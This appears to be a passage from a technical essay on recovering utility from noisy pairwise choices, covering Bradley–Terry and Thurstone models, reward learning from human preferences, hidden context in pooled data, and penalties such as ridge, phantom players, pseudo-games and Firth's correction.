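4. P(x over z) depends continuously on P(x over y) and P(y over z).

A utility function that satisfies Davidson and Marschak's rule then exists and is cardinal, meaning unique up to a linear transformation. The quadruple condition is necessary because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

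Equal choice frequencies imply equal gaps in utility. Pasta beats soup as often as curry beats pasta, so pasta's utility is midway between theirs on any noise curve. The holidaymaker's utilities are harder to recover because the frequencies differ. Bangkok beat Amsterdam 73% of the time, and Cardiff beat Bangkok 88% of the time. The second gap is twice the first on the logistic curve and 1.9 times the first on the normal curve. Without a curve, these frequencies show only that the second gap is larger. The third condition guarantees a destination that beats Bangkok exactly 73% of the time. If Cardiff also beats that destination 73% of the time, the second gap is exactly twice the first. Any other ratio can be measured to any precision with more intermediate destinations.

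A theorem that requires so many options is hard to apply to three cities. Sums of money would provide a continuous range, but people always choose the larger sum, which violates the first condition. Davidson and Marschak used bets partly for this reason, and matched them closely in value so that neither bet in a pair would be an obvious choice.

The uniqueness also depends on choosing to represent frequencies by *differences*. Baccelli and Mongin explain that if u represents the comparisons by differences, e^u represents them equally well by ratios. The diner's utilities of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to Luce strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Pasta is halfway up the first scale but only about a quarter of the way up the second, and both scales predict the same choice probabilities. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this refutes the view, since every theorem of this kind assumes some format. Their main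 objection is that Debreu's conditions concern only probabilities of choice and don't mention strength of preference. Defenders therefore need the further premise that errors become rarer as preferences become stronger, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Noise as the measuring instrument

On this view, differences in utility are inferred from how often people make errors, and Davidson and Marschak saw that this causes a problem when choices are deterministic. If someone always takes 6 cents over 5 cents and always takes $5,000 over nothing, Davidson and Marschak's rule makes the two differences in utility equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They suggested excluding probabilities of 0 and 1 from the rule, but did not work out how the theorem would have to change.

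*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) does this by giving each option two numbers. The first determines the choices that never vary. The second, called the Fechnerian utility, governs noisy choices between options whose first numbers are equal, so it has no role when every choice is deterministic. In the earlier table of four cities, Cardiff and Dublin would share one first number, and Bangkok and Amsterdam would share a lower one. Fechnerian utility would measure the difference in utility within each pair but not between the pairs.

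Measurement breaks down well before choices become perfectly consistent. The derivative of the log-odds shows how much an error in the frequency changes the estimated gap:

d/dP log(P / (1 − P)) = 1 / (P(1 − P))

| True frequency | Gap | Derivative | Estimated gap if the frequency is off by up to half a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 5.1 | 0.97 to 1.02 |
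| 88% | 1.99 | 9.5 | 1.95 to 2.04 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 101 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1,001 | 5.11 to infinity |

The number of answers needed to estimate the utility gap within a given margin of error is proportional to the derivative of the gap with respect to the choice frequency. A standard error of 0.1 in the gap takes about 500 answers when the choice frequency is 73% and about 10,000 when it is 99%.

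Collecting more answers does not correct the estimated strength of preference if people occasionally press the wrong button. Suppose someone's preference alone would lead them to choose the better option 99.99% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of 9.2 in a logistic model, but they press the wrong button on 1% of trials. The observed frequency is then about 99%, and the estimated gap is 4.6. When preference alone would make the choice nearly certain, the estimate mostly reflects how often the person presses the wrong button.

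### Learning rewards with and without noise

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines what noise contributes when software learns a task from human choices. A reward function assigns a number to each step of the task. People compare short segments of behaviour, and the standard model applies the logistic curve to the difference between the segments' total rewards. The paper calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers always lead to a reward function under which the best behaviour is the same as under the true one. This standard is looser than recovering the rewards themselves.

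They prove that the standard model fails to meet even this requirement when choices contain no noise. In their example, a safe action yields 0, while a risky one yields either a win or a loss of 10, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. A noiseless chooser prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so these choices cannot show which action the software should take.

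With noise, the answers can separate the two cases. Suppose the noise is large enough that the loss is 1 unit of noise and the win is either 1.1 or 0.9. People then choose safety over losing 73% of the time. They choose winning over safety 75% of the time if the risk is worth taking and 71% if it isn't. At the original size, with a unit of noise equal to a unit of reward, the answers still differ in principle, but the difference is very hard to detect. People would choose safety over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 choices, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000.

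In a second proof, which involves no chance outcomes, leaving a maze at once carries a penalty of 10 and a detour takes two steps. If the penalty is 4 per step, the detour's total is lower, at 8, but if it is 6, the total is higher, at 12. In both cases, someone who compares single steps without noise prefers a detour step to the exit.

Even with noise, adding the same constant to the reward for every step does not change choices between segments of equal length, but it can reverse what the software should do. With a reward of −1 per step, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly, while with +1 per step it is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues propose a model in which people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions, and prove that this model is identifiable with or without noise. In the first example, such a person would prefer taking a worthwhile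 risk to playing safe, even after seeing the risk turn out badly. Their answers therefore contain information about decisions under uncertainty that a ranking of outcomes lacks. The new model also predicted human participants' choices better than the standard one.

### When the noise level is unknown

An obvious objection is that choices cannot separate strong preferences from a low level of noise. Researchers often write the noise level into the model as a *rationality level* β, which is higher when there is less noise:

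P(i chosen over j) = F(β(u_i − u_j))

Defenders reply that, for a single chooser, the ambiguity affects only the unit of utility. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting β to 1, but they can instead fix it through the utilities, for example by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, and then estimate the noise. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate a utility function and the scale of the errors together by maximum likelihood. The defenders' reply assumes that the person is equally noisy on every pair, but Savage's boy is noisier on some pairs than on others.

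Comparing several people requires a stronger assumption, that they share the same utilities. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) shows that people's answers then identify the ratios of their rationality levels. Suppose one person chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, while another does so 88% and 98% of the time. The second person's log-odds are twice the first's on both pairs, so under this assumption the second is twice as rational. The absolute levels remain unknown, as they do for a single chooser. Without the assumption, the second person could also be just as noisy as the first but care twice as much, and these data cannot show whether the assumption is right to exclude that possibility.

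*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when software assumes the wrong rationality level. The software had to infer which of 1,000 candidate reward functions a simulated person was pursuing in a small grid world. One version assumed a rationality level of 1. Another estimated the level beforehand from 20 answers, five for each of four known reward functions, and a third was given the true level. Each then inferred an unknown reward function from five more answers. When the simulated person was very noisy, the version that assumed 1 did much worse than the others, while the version that estimated the level did about as well as the one given the true level. Underestimating rationality did much less harm than overestimating it.

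The asymmetry arises because the model makes mistakes much less probable when the assumed level is high. Under the true rewards, the probability of picking an option that is 1 unit worse is 27% at an assumed level of 1 and 0.005% at an assumed level of 10. At the higher level, a single mistake can therefore lead the software to almost rule out the true rewards. Assuming too low a level makes it draw weaker conclusions from each answer. The level matters here because the list of candidate rewards fixes their scale. If the software could scale the rewards freely, a maximum likelihood fit would compensate for the wrong level by shrinking or stretching them.

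Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five pairwise comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Estimating the rationality level improved what the software learned from the demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for the comparisons, because people answered almost all of them correctly. The researchers could estimate the level only because they told people which rewards to pursue. How to estimate it when people follow their own preferences is still an open question, and people may well be more or less careful with their own choices than with assigned ones.

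## The view that choices identify only the ranking

Ordinalists accept that the holidaymaker chooses Cardiff over Bangkok more reliably than Bangkok over Amsterdam, but deny that Cardiff must therefore be further above Bangkok than Bangkok is above Amsterdam. Cardiff might be only slightly better than Bangkok but easy to compare with it, like Savage's two bicycles. The usual models rule this out by assuming that every pair has the same amount of noise. Without that assumption, the holidaymaker's choice frequencies fit any utilities that keep the cities in the same order.

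### Relabelling the utilities

Suppose each pair of options has its own noise level, s_ij:

P(i chosen over j) = F((u_i − u_j) / s_ij)

This is the weak utility model, as described by Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?* To make it fit any spacing, choose new utilities v in the observed order, so that v_i is above v_j whenever i beats j more than half the time. Then set each noise level as follows:

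s_ij = (v_i − v_j) / F⁻¹(P(i chosen over j))

The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so the noise level is positive. Substituting it into the model reproduces the observed probability exactly. If two options each win half the time, their utilities must be equal, and any noise level fits.

The table applies this to the holidaymaker, using the logistic curve and two very different sets of utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff.

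| | Frequency | Log-odds | Gap with utilities 0, 1, 10 | Noise needed | Gap with utilities 0, 9, 10 | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok over Amsterdam | 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Cardiff over Bangkok | 88% | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cardiff over Amsterdam | 95% | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |

Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam in the first set and almost as good as Cardiff in the second, yet both sets predict the same choices. The original spacing of 0, 1 and 3 therefore comes from the logistic curve and the assumption of equal noise. Choices fit the weak utility model exactly when the usual choices are transitive, so the model requires only that the data give a consistent ranking.

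One objection is that the second set needs 18 times as much noise between Bangkok and Amsterdam as between Cardiff and Bangkok. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon's moderate utility model limits such differences by treating noise levels as distances, so the noise between Bangkok and Amsterdam can't exceed the noise between Bangkok and Cardiff plus the noise between Cardiff and Amsterdam. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) cites their proof that choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy a stronger form of transitivity. If someone usually chooses a over b and b over c, they must choose a over c more often than the less frequent of those two choices, unless all three frequencies are equal.

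If the curve is logistic, the triangle rule excludes both sets of utilities in the table. Bangkok must then lie between one ninth and five ninths of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which includes the original estimate of one third. But if the curve is also unknown, Bangkok could again be anywhere between Amsterdam and Cardiff. A curve that rose from 73% to 95% over a tiny range would make the required noise almost proportional to the gap in utility, and gaps along a line obey the triangle rule wherever Bangkok lies. Such a curve would be odd, but three frequencies are too few to exclude it. Debreu's theorem avoids this problem only when the noise is equal and the range of options is continuous.

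### What weaker assumptions leave

In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which needs no noise curve. It assumes only that the better option wins more than half the time, however much the noise varies from pair to pair. For pairwise choices, the estimator looks for the utilities that predict the most answers correctly:

score(u) = Σ c_ij · 1[u_i > u_j]

As before, c_ij is the number of times that i beat j. The bracket equals 1 if i has the higher utility and 0 otherwise. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 predict 256 of the holidaymaker's 300 answers correctly, and so do utilities of 0, 1 and 1,000. The next-best ranking, which puts Bangkok below Amsterdam, predicts only 210. The estimator works just as well on perfectly consistent choices, because doubling the utilities doesn't change the score and so the scale doesn't diverge.

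The estimator can recover more when utility depends on measured features. Suppose commuters usually pay £1 to save 15 minutes but usually refuse to pay £1 to save 5. If utility is a weighted sum of fare and travel time, a minute is worth between 6.7p and 20p to them. This doesn't contradict ordinalism, because the exchange rate between money and time follows from the ranking of journeys and stays the same under any relabelling of utility that preserves that ranking.

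More varied journeys would narrow the range, and a continuous range of fares could reduce it to a single value. With only a few fares and times, the weights may remain only partly identified (Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov, 2026). The same paper shows that the maximum score estimator can give a wider range than its assumptions justify. For example, if exactly half of the commuters' choices favour paying £1 to save 10 minutes, a minute must be worth 10p, but the score doesn't reflect this because either prediction gets half of the answers right. A range of possible weights can still be useful for prediction. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) derives prediction rules that limit the worst-case loss from not knowing which weights in the range are correct.

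Identifying even the ranking requires an assumption about noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, studied a theory of games in which players add random errors to the payoffs of their actions and choose the action with the highest total. They proved that the theory can fit any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability of being chosen, even if the errors average zero and are independent across actions. The same is true if every action's error has the same distribution, as long as the errors may be correlated. The proof also covers a single person choosing between options.

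In the two-city case, suppose Cardiff is 2 units better than Amsterdam and the person always perceives Cardiff's utility correctly. They overestimate Amsterdam's by 3 units 90% of the time and underestimate it by 27 units the other 10%, so their errors average zero. They choose Amsterdam, the worse city, 90% of the time. We can produce any other frequency by changing the 90% and adjusting the 27 so that the errors still average zero. As Haile and colleagues note, choice frequencies from a single menu then contain no information about the underlying payoffs.

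Ordinalists can exclude this case by adopting Manski's assumption, or by defining the better option as the one the person usually chooses. Cardinalists can assume that the noise stays the same when the options change. This assumption is testable because it predicts, for example, that the person won't choose Amsterdam less often if it becomes more attractive and nothing else changes. An experimenter who knows the payoffs can also vary them to trace out the noise curve. Haile and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether noise is this stable. One noise distribution fitted different versions of the traveller's dilemma game, but other researchers rejected a fixed distribution or found that it predicted poorly across games. Some suggested that the noise varies with the size of the payoffs.

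### Pairs that are hard to compare

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) provides direct evidence that noise differs between pairs. Participants chose phone plans for a hypothetical customer with known data usage. One plan in each pair was objectively cheaper, and participants could earn more by choosing it. The plans had two to four kinds of charge, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, and some problems appeared twice.

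Their measure of how easy a comparison is divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute. An option with values of 10, 7 and 9 on three attributes is better in total by 3 than one with values of 3, 15 and 5, but the attributes differ by 7, 8 and 4, so the ratio is 3/19, or about 0.16. If the first option's values are instead 3, 14 and 9, it is still better by 3, but the attributes differ by only 0, 1 and 4, so the ratio rises to 0.6. The ratio is at its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute.

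People gave different answers to the same problem about 5% of the time when the ratio was near 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest. The relationship was unchanged when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the overall difference in value. Someone who picks the cheaper plan 97.4% of the time will contradict themselves on about 5% of repeats, and someone who picks it 89% of the time will do so on about 20%. The Bradley–Terry model would convert these two choice rates into utility gaps of 3.6 and 2.1, even if the cheaper plan saved the same amount of money in both cases.

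Shubatt and Yang assume that people receive a noisy signal about which option is better, but not about how much better it is. Their reason is that two options can each be easy to compare with a third but hard to compare with each other. If people perceived the sizes of differences, knowing how far each was above the third would tell them how far apart the two were. This model suits ordinalists because the noise in the signal need not measure value.

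The same model also provides the best reply to them, because once the researcher specifies how difficulty depends on the attributes, rich enough choice data determine both the weight of each attribute and the curve that links the ratio to choice frequency. The model explained 70% of the predictable variation in choices between phone plans, and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments. So cardinal measurement is still possible under unequal noise when researchers can measure what makes comparisons difficult. This is much easier for phone plans than for holiday destinations, and the resulting spacing between utilities depends partly on the assumption that the values of separate attributes add up.

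### Frequencies that count people

Pooled answers can look noisy even if no individual ever changes their answer, as with the tea and coffee drinkers earlier. The table shows 100 imaginary people, each with a fixed ranking.

| Ranking, best first | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | 61 |
| Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok | 22 |
| Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam | 12 |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | 5 |

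Together they choose Bangkok over Amsterdam 73 times, Cardiff over Bangkok 88 times and Cardiff over Amsterdam 95 times, exactly as the holidaymaker did. The log-odds also add up, although the frequencies contain no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything. Any Bradley–Terry or Thurstone probabilities can arise this way, because the pooled answers follow the same formula if impressions vary randomly between people but each person's stay fixed. In pooled data, therefore, a successful test of additivity doesn't show that frequencies measure strength of preference.

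Pooling can also make additivity fail. Si discusses a snack experiment by John Clithero with the following results. The last column averages each snack's two frequencies.

| | over KitKat | over Fruit Snacks | over M&M's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat | – | 61% | 84% | 72.5% |
| Fruit Snacks | 39% | – | 42% | 40.5% |
| M&M's | 16% | 58% | – | 37% |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two results that KitKat will beat Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, far above the actual 61%. A population of people with fixed rankings, in which 39% put Fruit Snacks first, would produce exactly these frequencies, so the gap does not show that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare.

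If we fit the model anyway, with equally many answers for each pair, the utilities are 0 for M&M's, 0.10 for Fruit Snacks and 1.02 for KitKat. The fit puts Fruit Snacks above M&M's, although 58% of choices between the two went to M&M's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They assume unlimited answers, spread evenly over all pairs, and add a ridge penalty because a best fit may not otherwise exist. At the best fit, every option a satisfies

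Σ_b P(a chosen over b) = Σ_b F(û_a − û_b) + k·û_a

where F is the logistic curve and k is a positive number proportional to the penalty. The right-hand side rises with a's utility, so the option with the most wins gets the highest utility. Ranking options by their average share of wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Fruit Snacks rank above M&M's because they did much better against KitKat.

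Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave them. Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2. If the 20% gained only 2, showing it would lower average utility by 0.4. In both cases, the pooled answers are 80 to 20 against showing it. A method that uses only these answers therefore cannot reliably rank options by average utility, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

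They also find that the ranking by average utility is usually still recoverable if the hidden differences are independent of each other and have the same distribution for every option. The chatbot example violates this condition because the information matters far more to some users than the alternative does.

Researchers can also test for pooling or model it. For three options, Si's test adds the frequencies of A over B, B over C and C over A. Any fixed ranking agrees with at least one of these choices and at most two, so in a mixture of fixed rankings the frequencies must add up to between 1 and 2. The snack results add up to 1.81. Frequencies of 90%, 90% and 40% would add up to 2.2, which would require some individuals to waver, with A and C harder to compare than the other pairs. Si found that differences between people explained the results better than differences in difficulty did,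 both in Clithero's experiment and in another on judging images. Pooling doesn't affect Shubatt and Yang's result, since they measured how often the same person changed their answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues model the pooling by estimating a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic's collection of judgements of chatbot responses, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the halves were combined. This drop revealed the conflict between the two instructions, although the method used no data on which one raters had followed. Given pairs of responses to prompts that try to trick a chatbot into causing harm, a standard reward model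 scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. With another version of the method, scoring responses by the low end of their estimated distributions cut this to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But the impossibility result still applies, so the averages of these distributions may not rank the responses correctly by average utility.

### Scores that reflect how the data were collected

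Some data sets label responses as winners and losers without anyone having compared them. Suppose a developer treats every response from a strong language model as a winner and every response from a weak one as a loser. For one question, the strong model gives a certain short answer 30% of the time and a certain long answer 20% of the time. The weak model gives the same short answer 10% of the time and the same long answer 40% of the time. The short answer beats the long one in 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, of all pairs, and the long answer beats the short one in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The short answer therefore wins 86% of the pairs that contain both.

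Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly whenever winners and losers are generated independently of each other. The score of a response y is then

score(y) = log(probability of generating y as a winner / probability of generating y as a loser)

The short answer scores log 3, or 1.10, and the long one log 0.5, or −0.69, a gap of 1.79, which corresponds to 86% on the logistic curve. In this example the scores measure how differently the two models write. Pukdee and colleagues also show that any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from a process of this kind, so a perfect fit does not prove that the scores measure value.

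This objection is much weaker when a person judges every pair. How often a pair appears in the data then doesn't affect each option's probability of winning. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are enough answers, the fit recovers the same utility gaps from any selection of pairs that connects the options.

If the model is wrong, the fitted utilities depend on how often each pair is asked about. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit converges to the nearest Bradley–Terry model, which they call a projection. The nearest model has the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between true and predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the snack experiment, if the researcher asked about M&M's and Fruit Snacks ten times as often as about the other pairs, and the choice frequencies within each pair stayed the same, the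 fitted utilities would be 0 for Fruit Snacks, 0.27 for M&M's and 1.11 for KitKat. M&M's and Fruit Snacks would change places in the ranking.

A researcher can detect such a problem by comparing predicted frequencies with observed ones, but not by checking whether the utilities converge as data accumulate. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences among 16 items that no Bradley–Terry model could fit exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those of the nearest model, but the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the model was correct. Additivity is therefore a constraint that data can violate, which is the cardinalists' main answer to the charge that they merely assume a spacing.

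### Which replies need inconsistent answers

Testing additivity or the shape of F requires choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because the log-odds of a choice that never varies are infinite.

Modelling the difficulty of comparisons doesn't help with choices such as £20 over £10 either. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the ratio is 1 whenever one option is at least as good on every attribute and better on some. The model therefore predicts the same accuracy for £20 over £10 as for £1,000 over £10, so these choices cannot show which gap in utility is larger.

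Models of pooled answers can estimate strengths of preference even when every individual is consistent, but only if people disagree with each other, so that the pooled frequencies lie strictly between 0 and 1. If everyone prefers £20 to £10, for example, the pooled answers give no more information about strength of preference than one person's answer. When people do disagree, the data show how tastes vary across a population, and inferring strengths of preference from that variation requires a further assumption about how utilities are distributed.

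Maximum score estimation does not require people to choose inconsistently. If utility is a weighted sum of fare and time, a commuter who always pays £1 to save 15 minutes but never pays it to save 5 values a minute at between 6.7p and 20p. These choices show how much money the commuter would give up to save time, but not how much better off the saving makes them.

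## The view that a penalty or prior properly completes the estimate

If one player beats another five times in a row, maximum likelihood puts the chance of a sixth win at 100% and the gap in strength between the players at infinity. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, argues from this example that an infinite gap describes the likelihood correctly but predicts poorly, because five games can't justify a probability of one. The same problem arises with preferences, because the holidaymaker who picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 73% of the time will pick it five times in a row about 21% of the time. An analyst who sees those five choices and predicts Bangkok with certainty will be wrong about more than a quarter of later choices.

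Many statisticians therefore treat an infinite estimate as a sign of too little data, and add what they knew beforehand, such as that in most pairs the worse option sometimes wins. A penalty or a prior distribution makes this knowledge explicit, so others can check or change it.

### The ridge penalty as a normal prior

Suppose that, before seeing any answers, an analyst expects the utilities to follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the density of this prior. Taking logarithms gives

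log posterior = Σ c_ij log F(u_i − u_j) − Σ u_i² / (2σ²) + constant

This is the ridge objective with λ = 1/(2σ²), so the ridge estimate is the peak of the posterior distribution. An analyst who sets λ to 0.5 is using a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Under the logistic model, that analyst expects the better option to win no more than 80% of the time in about two thirds of pairs.

The ridge objective has exactly one peak, whatever the comparison results. The log-likelihood can't exceed zero, while the penalty grows without limit as the utilities grow in magnitude, so the best fit must be finite. It is also unique, because the log-likelihood is concave for the logistic and normal curves, and subtracting the squared utilities makes the objective strictly concave.

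The penalty also fixes the zero point. Adding a constant c to all n utilities leaves the likelihood unchanged, but changes the sum of squares:

Σ (u_i + c)² = Σ u_i² + 2c Σ u_i + nc²

When a constant c is added to every utility, the ridge penalty is smallest if c is minus the average utility, so the fitted utilities sum to zero. If someone never compares a European city with an Asian one, the fitted utilities sum to zero within each group. The ridge estimate then makes the average European city exactly as good as the average Asian one, although the answers contain no evidence about this.

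For the two players, the fitted utilities are g/2 and −g/2, where the gap g satisfies 5(1 − F(g)) = λg. With λ at 0.5 and the logistic curve, the gap is 1.63 and the predicted chance of a sixth win is 84%.

### Pseudo-games and phantom players

Glickman derives two other penalties from imaginary results, which are easier to explain to people who think in wins and losses. The first method gives every pair of competitors δ extra wins in each direction, where δ can be a fraction. If ℓ(u) is the log-likelihood of the real results and p_ij is the probability that i beats j, the new objective is

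ℓ(u) + δ Σ_{i<j} log[p_ij (1 − p_ij)]

The added term is largest when every probability is 50%, so these *pseudo-games* pull the utilities together.

An analyst can choose δ by answering a question about prediction. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known about them, how likely is A to win again? Calling the answer q,

q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ), and so δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

An answer of 99% gives δ = 1/98, 75% gives ½, and two thirds gives 1. The formula assumes that A and B are the only competitors. In a league of 30 teams that has played only one game, the winner and loser also have pseudo-games against the other 28 teams. A δ of 1/98 then gives the winner an 87% chance of beating the same opponent again, instead of 99%.

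The second method adds a *phantom player* whose utility is always zero. Each real competitor gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it:

ℓ(u) + ρ Σ_i log[F(u_i)(1 − F(u_i))]

This term depends on each utility separately, so it fixes the zero point, as the ridge penalty does. Pseudo-games depend only on differences between utilities, so the analyst still needs a convention such as making the utilities sum to zero.

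On the logistic curve, both penalties resemble the ridge penalty when utilities are small, because

log[F(x)(1 − F(x))] ≈ −2 log 2 − x²/4

The constant has no effect on the fit, so a phantom player acts like a ridge penalty with λ ≈ ρ/4. For pseudo-games we have to add up the squared differences over all pairs. If there are J competitors and their utilities sum to zero,

Σ_{i<j} (u_i − u_j)² = J Σ u_i²

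which gives λ ≈ δJ/4. The factor J explains why the same δ had more effect in the league of 30.

The two penalties stop resembling each other when utilities are large, because the ridge penalty grows with the square of the utility while the phantom player's penalty grows almost linearly. This difference is specific to the logistic curve. With the normal curve, log(1 − Φ(x)) falls roughly as −x²/2, so games against the phantom player also penalise extreme utilities quadratically.

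Either method works in standard logistic regression software. The analyst adds δ to every count to include pseudo-games, or appends one weighted row per competitor to include the phantom player.

### Firth's penalty

The statistician David Firth proposed another penalty in 1993 for a different purpose. Maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression tend to lie too far from zero, and Firth wanted to reduce this bias. The objective is

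ℓ(u) + ½ log |XᵀWX|

X is the table of comparisons from the logistic regression version of the model, with one option's utility set to zero. W contains a weight of p(1 − p) for each comparison, and the determinant measures how much information the comparisons provide about the utilities. If n_ij is the number of times that i and j meet, and w_ij = n_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij), then for three options the determinant is

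w_AB w_AC + w_AB w_BC + w_AC w_BC

If A's utility goes to infinity while the others stay fixed, w_AB and w_AC go to zero. Every product in the determinant contains at least one of them, so the determinant goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. An infinite utility can therefore never be the best fit. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, prove that the estimates are finite if X has full rank, which here means that the comparisons connect all the options. The penalty doesn't help with cities on two continents if nobody has compared a city on one with a city on the other.

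The added term is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who want the same prior whether they describe the model in utilities, strengths or probabilities. With two options, adding it is equivalent to giving each option half an extra win. An option that wins five comparisons out of five is then treated as winning 5.5 out of 6, so its estimated probability of winning is 92%.

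Kosmidis and Firth illustrate the method with basketball. By 3 December 2014, the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games that season. Standard software, fitted to the league's 262 games up to then, estimated their ability as 19.24 below that of the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. A routine significance test on these figures gives no evidence that the teams differ, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. Firth's penalty gives a finite gap and a usable standard error.

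However, for any fixed number of games, the usual confidence intervals cannot contain the true gap if it is large enough. The games have only finitely many possible results, so the method can produce only finitely many intervals, all of them bounded. This argument requires only that the estimates and their standard errors be finite, so it also applies to the other penalties.

### What makes a prior reasonable

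Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets out four requirements for a prior that rates sports teams fairly:

1. Swapping two teams makes no difference.
2. Swapping wins and losses reverses the ratings and changes nothing else.
3. The total probability is finite, so it can be scaled to one.
4. Adding a team that plays no games doesn't change the predictions for the others.

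A prior that treats all utilities as equally likely fails the third requirement. Its posterior peaks at the maximum likelihood estimate, so it has no finite peak when that estimate is infinite. A Dirichlet prior, which spreads a fixed total of strength over the teams, fails the second requirement. The Jeffreys prior fails the fourth requirement. For two teams about to play each other twice, it gives a 75% chance that the same team will win both games. Adding a third team that plays nobody raises this to 78%.

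The prior that corresponds to pseudo-games also fails the fourth requirement, as expected from the factor of J in its ridge approximation. Two of the families Whelan considers meet all four requirements. One gives each utility an independent normal distribution, as the ridge penalty does. The other uses independent generalised logistic distributions and is equivalent to adding a phantom player. A rating system for American college hockey used a phantom player in 1993, giving each team half a win and half a loss against it.

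These requirements fit leagues better than they fit some preferences. An analyst who studies choices between £10 and £20 knows that people prefer £20, so has no reason to adopt a prior that treats the two amounts alike.

A full Bayesian analysis reports the whole posterior distribution instead of only its peak. Suppose an analyst initially considers every win probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After five wins out of five, the posterior mean is 6/7, or 86%, and a 95% interval runs from 54% to 99.6%. The corresponding interval for the utility gap is 0.16 to 5.5. Its width shows how little five games establish, which a single estimate of 1.8 would not show.

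With more options, computers approximate the posterior by drawing random samples from it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) does this for comparative judgement, in which teachers mark essays by choosing the better of two. The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates the spread of the prior along with the utilities. The samples give the probability that each essay holds each rank, which helps the program choose the next pair. In simulations, this method usually recovered the true ranking more accurately than one that estimates each pair's preference separately. Replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses had little effect when noise was moderate.

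### How much the choice of penalty matters

The table applies the four penalties to a case where one player wins every game against another, using the logistic curve. The settings make the first three penalties equivalent for small gaps.

| Penalty | Depends on | Fixes the zero point | Growth at large values | Gap after 5 wins | Gap after 5,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0.5 | Each utility | Yes | Quadratic | 1.63 | 7.23 |
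| Phantom player, ρ = 2 | Each utility | Yes | Linear | 1.67 | 7.86 |
| Pseudo-games, δ = 1 | Differences, all pairs | No | Linear | 1.79 | 8.52 |
| Firth | Differences, compared pairs | No | Linear | 2.40 | 9.21 |

After five wins, the first three penalties give a sixth win a probability of 84% to 86%. After 5,000 wins, all three give a loss a very low probability, but the ridge estimate implies about one loss in 1,400 games and the pseudo-game estimate one in 5,000. The choice between these penalties therefore matters little when competitors are fairly close, but more when one almost always wins.

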